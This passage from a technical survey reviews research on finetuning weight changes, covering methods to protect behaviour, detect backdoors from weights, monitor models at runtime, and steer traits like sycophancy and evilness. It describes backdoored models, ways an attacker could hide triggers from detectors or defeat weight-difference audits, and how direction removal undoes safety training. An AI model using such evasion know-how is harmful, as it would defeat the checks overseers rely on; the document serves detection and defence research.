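Developers can penalise changes in the model's outputs instead of restricting its weights. The penalty compares the original and finetuned models' predictions on a set of examples where they should stay the same. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move further apart.

For a small weight change u, the average KL divergence is approximately ½uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher matrix, built from the gradients of the model's log-probabilities on those examples. To this order of approximation, a change orthogonal to all of these gradients adds no penalty, and other changes add a larger penalty the more they alter the predictions. Like projection, the penalty therefore depends on the direction of the change, but it allows the old behaviour to change if the new task benefits enough. It also compares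 final outputs during training, so it can respond to changes in any layer.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting unwanted effects of finetuning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to stop it from becoming misaligned on other subjects. Simply adding these examples to the training data didn't help. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned less of the intended task. A KL penalty and direct preference optimization gave the best trade-offs.

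Unlike the layer methods, their version of projection removed the component of each task gradient that lay along the gradient on the alignment data, then passed the rest to the optimizer. As with orthogonal weight changes, this protects the loss on those data only to first order, and an optimizer such as Adam can weaken even that protection. The method's relatively poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether protecting hidden inputs layer by layer works.

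Projection did better in Azarbal and colleagues' second experiment. They trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model improved at mathematics but also became more likely to agree with wrong answers. To counter this, they used examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and honest disagreement, but results varied widely across the six training seeds, so this is only weak evidence that it beats a KL penalty.

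The choice of examples also mattered. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. Projections and output penalties both protect behaviour only as far as the sample represents it.

### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation finetuning doesn't need examples of the behaviour it is meant to protect. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) use interpretability tools to find directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. During finetuning, they remove each hidden state's component along these directions. For a single direction with unit vector c, the hidden state h becomes h − (c·h)c.

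A matrix applied to the result receives only inputs orthogonal to c, so c becomes an unseen direction and plain gradient steps can't change the matrix's response to it. Adam or LoRA can still change that response, as they can for any unseen direction. The same removal applies to the backward signal, so the gradient that reaches earlier layers has no component along c and doesn't push them to produce more of the concept.

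The method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold without making the model worse at its finetuning task. This supports the idea that the directions available during training affect how a model generalises, not only what it forgets. However, the method depends on finding the right directions, and a model may represent the same concept in other directions too.

Because the removal stops after training, the layer can also give wrong outputs on the very inputs it was finetuned on. Suppose c is (1, 0) and we finetune a layer with weights (2, 1) on the input (1, 1) with the label 5. With the c component removed, the layer receives only (0, 1), so its weights move to (2, 5). Its response to c stays at 2, as intended. But when the full input returns, the layer outputs 7 instead of 5, because its old response of 2 to c is added to the 5 it learned to output without c.

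## Reading finetuned models from their weight changes

People who have a finetuned model and its pretrained weights can look for structure in ΔW without the finetuning data. How much can they learn this way about what finetuning taught the model, including behaviour its developers did not disclose?

### What the singular vectors mean

The singular value decomposition writes any weight change as a sum of rank-one parts,

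ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

where the vᵢ are the input singular vectors, the uᵢ are the output singular vectors and the σᵢ are the singular values, largest first. Finetuning therefore changes the layer's output on a hidden input x by

ΔWx = Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ.

Each part responds to inputs with a component along the input singular vector vᵢ and adds a multiple of the output singular vector uᵢ, so the two vectors show what triggers the change and what it adds to the output. If finetuning teaches a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contains a code word, v₁ would ideally point along the hidden input that the code word produces, and u₁ along a direction that makes French words more likely.

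In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out that v₁ is parallel to the finetuning input when there is only one. With many inputs, singular vectors may not match individual behaviours. Suppose ΔW is the sum of two equally strong changes, one that responds to (1, 0) and writes (1, 0), and one that responds to (0.6, 0.8) and writes (0, 1). The top input singular vector is then (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two inputs, and the top output singular vector is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two outputs. Singular vectors must be orthogonal, so the decomposition mixes behaviours whose inputs overlap.

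The signs of uᵢ and vᵢ are also arbitrary, because reversing both leaves ΔW the same. So an output direction associated with French isn't enough to tell whether finetuning made French more or less likely.

### Turning directions into words

One way to interpret an output direction is to take its dot product with the vector the model uses to score each token. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) used this to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Bulut finetuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, to write code. Some versions had a backdoor that made the code send its web requests to a different host.

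A script found the top 16 output singular vectors of ΔW for every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the tokens that best matched them. It also computed how the whole change to the last MLP affected token scores. Another language model read a one-page summary of the results and a description of what the finetuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut deleted the lines that showed the backdoor, the model flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence.

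The singular vectors alone would have been less useful. In three models that Bulut examined, the top 16 accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to a typical layer's MLP output matrix. The singular vectors showed both the original host ending and its replacement in only 10 of 17 backdoored models.

Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. Bulut also gave the reader a list of tokens that finetuning had made more likely on six example tasks, a comparison similar to Kocher and colleagues'. With this list, the reader flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. Of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, it flagged 41 from the list and none from the weights. LoRA's random input directions don't obviously explain the failure from weights, because half of the page depends only on output directions.

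The input side of ΔW can reveal the trigger itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the weight changes in early layers act on each token's hidden vector. The raw ranking of tokens by this measure was nearly useless, because the rankings from two unrelated clean models with the same base had a correlation of 0.78. If the hidden inputs for all text share a large component, almost any finetuning data will change the weights along it, which would explain the correlation.

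Khilar therefore scored each token by how far it differed from its usual value in several clean finetuned models. The top-scoring token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But an attacker who penalised this score during training could hide the trigger without weakening the backdoor. When all the weights that the method uses were restored to their pretrained values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method finds a trace of the trigger that is useful for detection, but this trace is not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work.

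### Monitoring a model while it runs

Zhong and Raghunathan use the output singular vectors to monitor a finetuned model while it runs. For each layer, they take the top 20 vectors from the attention output matrix and the top 20 from the second MLP matrix. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the smallest and largest cosine between its hidden states and each vector. They then flag any later input whose cosine with a vector falls outside that vector's range. To steer the model back toward its old behaviour, they can remove the hidden state's component along that vector.

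They also derive an upper bound on the false alarm rate. If n conversations come from the same distribution, the newest is equally likely to have any rank along a given direction, so it sets a new minimum or maximum with probability 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2t/n, or about 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were much lower, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same conversations.

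The main tests used models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The table shows the percentage of triggered conversations that raised an alarm, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary ones. The trigger types differ in wording and number of phrases.

| Finetuning method | Trigger types | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four of the five | 100 | 0.2–0.4 |
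| LoRA | The fifth, with several triggers | 66.7 | 0.2 |
| Full finetuning | Three | 93.3–100 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | One, in five models | 99.8 | 0.7 |

The researchers attribute the poor result for the fifth LoRA model to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations, such as "2024". With rarer words, detection from the prompt alone rose from 27% to 53%, but detection over the whole conversation rose only to 70%.

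The fully finetuned models were a fairly easy test. About half of their 1,252 training examples contained the complete trigger, which gave it a large influence on ΔW. A trigger in one example out of a thousand might not appear among the top 20 directions. For two of the three trigger types, the method detected every triggered prompt after 100 training steps, although the backdoors matured only at around step 250. So the directions seem to reflect training on the trigger before the model has fully learned to respond to it.

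A hidden state can have a large component along u₁ because ΔW produced it or because the pretrained weights already did, so the monitor doesn't measure the effect of ΔW directly. The size of v₁·x would distinguish these cases, at least for one layer.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models that developers had trained to forget a subject. The method detected 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of those about harmful content in another, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security in a third. Removing the directions in the third model recovered 77% of its original performance on biology questions. Removing them also weakened the refusals of the model trained to avoid harmful content, so the method can undo safety training as well as monitor it.

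### What the method found in released models

Zhong and Raghunathan audited released models by running a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, a language model summarised the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 directions for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. The researchers then gave each model 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

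These summaries are better for suggesting experiments than for reconstructing the training data. In OLMo, whose data are public, political text made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the finetuning examples the researchers sampled, but no summary mentioned politics. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% but appeared in three summaries. Such mismatches can occur because examples that the model already predicts well add little to ΔW. The word "multilingual" appeared in 47% to 67% of the summaries, which may reflect the conversations more than the finetuning.

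This kind of audit can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations. If no conversation contains a backdoor's trigger, the audit will miss the backdoor. The method also requires the pretrained weights. Using the singular vectors of the finetuned weights alone gave perfect detection for some models and nearly random results for others. An attacker could reorder the model's hidden dimensions so that subtracting the pretrained weights no longer gives a meaningful ΔW, though the unusual size of the difference would reveal the reordering.

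### Safety finetuning and a null space

Reading ΔW can also show how a known kind of finetuning works. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied training that teaches a model to refuse unsafe requests. They report that this training changes the MLP weights slightly and moves unsafe inputs into a null space. This does not mean that the layer learns to output zero for those inputs.

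They measure the null space of W_ITᵀ, where W_IT is the first MLP matrix of a transformer block after instruction finetuning but before safety finetuning. This null space contains the directions orthogonal to every output of W_IT. Suppose W_IT has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Its third output is always zero, so the null space of W_ITᵀ is the line through (0, 0, 1). If safety finetuning changes the third row to (0, 1), the output for the input (0, 1) changes from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1), while the output for (1, 0) stays the same. Later layers can now use the third output to recognise the input (0, 1) as unsafe.

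Jain and colleagues trained small transformers, with about three million parameters, on artificial sentences that pair an operation with its object. The pairing determines whether a request is safe, just as "design" is harmless before "bicycle" but not before "bomb". They then measured how much of each leading output singular vector of ΔW lay in an approximate null space of W_ITᵀ, which excludes the output directions that account for 99% of the sum of W_IT's squared singular values.

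The leading vectors lay mostly in this null space, but the shape of the matrix explains part of that result. The first MLP matrix in these models turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs span at most 192 of 768 dimensions. A random output direction would have about 87% of its length in the null space. The comparison with ordinary instruction finetuning is more informative. The vectors from that finetuning lay much less in the null space.

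The input side gives clearer evidence. Jain and colleagues computed σᵢvᵢ·x for hidden inputs x of equal length and found that the values were larger for unsafe requests and close to zero for safe ones. We would expect this because ΔW is a sum of gradient steps. Before safety training, the model follows both kinds of request, so it makes large errors on the unsafe ones and few on the safe ones, and the unsafe inputs contribute most of ΔW.

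As a result, hidden states form safe and unsafe clusters. For each input, the researchers subtracted the hidden state's distance to the average safe state from its distance to the average unsafe state. This difference was generally positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, especially in deeper layers, and stronger safety training increased the gap. They also scaled the weight change, using W_IT + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 and beyond moved the clusters further apart, which is good evidence that ΔW causes the separation. Values above 1 also made the model trained with the weakest method more robust without harming its performance on safe requests.

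This account also helps explain why safety training fails on some adversarial inputs. Successful attacks produced hidden states similar to those of safe requests, so ΔW had little effect on them.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. The Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models formed clusters that their base models lacked, and the weight changes in Llama-2 also lay mostly in the null space of the transposed base weights. But Meta did not release a version of Llama-2 with only instruction finetuning, so this ΔW combines instruction and safety training. Even a random direction would have about 79% of its length in that null space, because Llama-2's first MLP matrix maps 4,096 inputs to 11,008 outputs.

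### Do safety and usefulness share directions?

If safety had output directions of its own, developers could protect it by preventing later finetuning from changing the weights in those directions. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the leading output singular vectors of the difference. They then finetuned the aligned models further on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers.

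In one test, they kept only the part of the new weight change that wrote along the leading alignment directions. Whether the new data were useful or harmful, these directions held no more of the change's energy than the same number of random directions, but they affected behaviour more. The table, calculated from the reported scores, shows how much of the finetuning effect remained with half of the alignment directions. The mathematics columns show gains on GSM8K, and the harm columns show increases in how harmful a language model judged the answers to be.

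| Model | Mathematics, leading half | Mathematics, random half | Harm, leading half | Harm, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify learning in general, because both mathematics and harm increase. The figures support this, but they don't show that the directions amplify both equally. In Llama-2-7B and the two smaller Qwen models, the leading half kept roughly twice as much of the harm as the random half, but at most a third more of the mathematics. The mathematics comparison is imprecise because it depends on accuracy differences of one or two points.

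Another experiment tested whether harm could be removed after finetuning on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Removing the part of the update along the leading alignment directions made the model less harmful but also worse at mathematics. It reduced harm no faster than removing random directions did, and it reduced mathematical ability more.

The researchers also compared the main output directions of different weight changes directly. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthogonal unit vectors spanning two subspaces of k₁ and k₂ dimensions, their overlap is

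‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖²/min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when one contains the other. If there were a safety subspace, alignment and harmful finetuning should have a large overlap, since both change safety. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, but the largest overlap was between useful and harmful finetuning. The hidden states from mathematical and harmful prompts also overlapped, sometimes more than those from two sets of harmful prompts.

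### Are the two findings compatible?

Jain and colleagues found a weight change that responds mainly to unsafe inputs, while Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions that belong only to safety. Both findings can be true because their tests on weights measure different sides of ΔW.

Suppose the weight change from safety finetuning responds to the input (0, 1) and writes along u, while the change from mathematics finetuning responds to (1, 0) and also writes along u. The safety change has no effect on the mathematics input, so it counts as specific to unsafe requests under the input-side test. But because both changes write along the same direction, removing u from later updates would damage mathematics.

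The overlap between hidden states doesn't contradict the clusters either. Suppose safe prompts produce the states (2, 1) and (1, 2), while unsafe ones produce (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). Both pairs span the plane, so their overlap is 1. But the entries sum to 3 for safe prompts and −3 for unsafe ones, so the sum separates them perfectly. So shared subspaces don't rule out a linear classifier for unsafe prompts, despite the wording of the paper's title.

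Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusals in a particular model, but they reject the stronger claim that such directions encode only safety and remain stable through further training. Their results are a serious problem for defences that filter output directions, but apply less directly to GuardSpace, which protects a layer's responses to harmful inputs.

Later papers disagree about the stronger claim. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tests whether different datasets identify the same safety-related weights, and concludes that safety probably has no separable subspace or consistently identifiable region. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety directions become easy to separate in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that decomposes hidden states into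 a larger set of rarely active features. These directions could still overlap with others in the original space, where superposition lets features outnumber dimensions.

### Guard models after harmless finetuning

Guard models are language models that check requests for harmful content before another model handles them. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, finetuned three guard models with LoRA on 2,000 ordinary instructions. They measured how many of 20 harmful prompts each model refused. They also measured the separation between hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, defined as the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups.

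| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard 8B | 5% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.01 |

Only Granite Guardian's results fit well with the researchers' conclusion that geometry predicts safety behaviour. LlamaGuard refused more often as its separation fell, and WildGuard refused less often as its separation rose slightly. With only 20 prompts, each one changes the refusal rate by five percentage points. Refusal is also a poor test of models designed to classify requests. Keyword matching could not classify 90% of LlamaGuard's answers even before finetuning.

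Granite Guardian's collapse may have a simpler cause than the loss of a safety boundary. After finetuning, the distance between the two average hidden states was 0.00, and so were the measures of their similarity to the original states. Hidden states of zero for every prompt would give exactly these values, so a numerical failure could explain them equally well.

The evidence for WildGuard is better. On four sets of harmful prompts, finetuning increased the share of successful attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. Finetuning on ordinary instructions can have this effect if their hidden inputs overlap with those of harmful requests. Penalizing movement along directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts reduced the share to 3.6%.

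### Steering and monitoring with weight differences

Researchers can also look for a chosen trait in ΔW instead of interpreting its singular vectors. In contrastive weight steering, they finetune the same model twice on answers to simple questions, once with answers that show the trait and once with answers that show its opposite. If the finetuned parameters are θ₊ and θ₋, the trait's direction is

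w = θ₊ − θ₋.

The subtraction removes the changes the two runs have in common. For example, if one run changes two weights by (3, 1) and the other changes them by (3, −1), the difference is (0, 2). Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it.

In tests on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, weight steering often generalised further than adding a direction to the hidden states. It was better at changing the content of answers, not just their tone. It also restored refusals of harmful requests phrased as school mathematics problems, after training had taught the model never to refuse such problems. But simply mixing refusals into the training data also generalised surprisingly far.

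The same direction, w, can be used to monitor finetuning, because its cosine with a new finetuning change should be higher if finetuning has strengthened the trait. With a few exceptions, a direction for "evil" behaviour distinguished controls from models finetuned on data that cause emergent misalignment. This did not require a prompt on which the models misbehaved. These experiments used LoRA, which worked better for monitoring than full finetuning. LoRA changes from runs that differ only in random seed can have a cosine near zero, so a low value may not rule out the trait.

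The method's developers call it crude. They tested relatively simple tasks, compared it with only one main method of steering hidden states, and checked for side effects mostly with narrow multiple-choice questions. A single evilness score, which may be unreliable, also gives model developers little guidance on what to do next. The method may detect only the kinds of misalignment that people can already recognise and demonstrate in training data. It would also miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning during use rather than from a trait that training strengthened.
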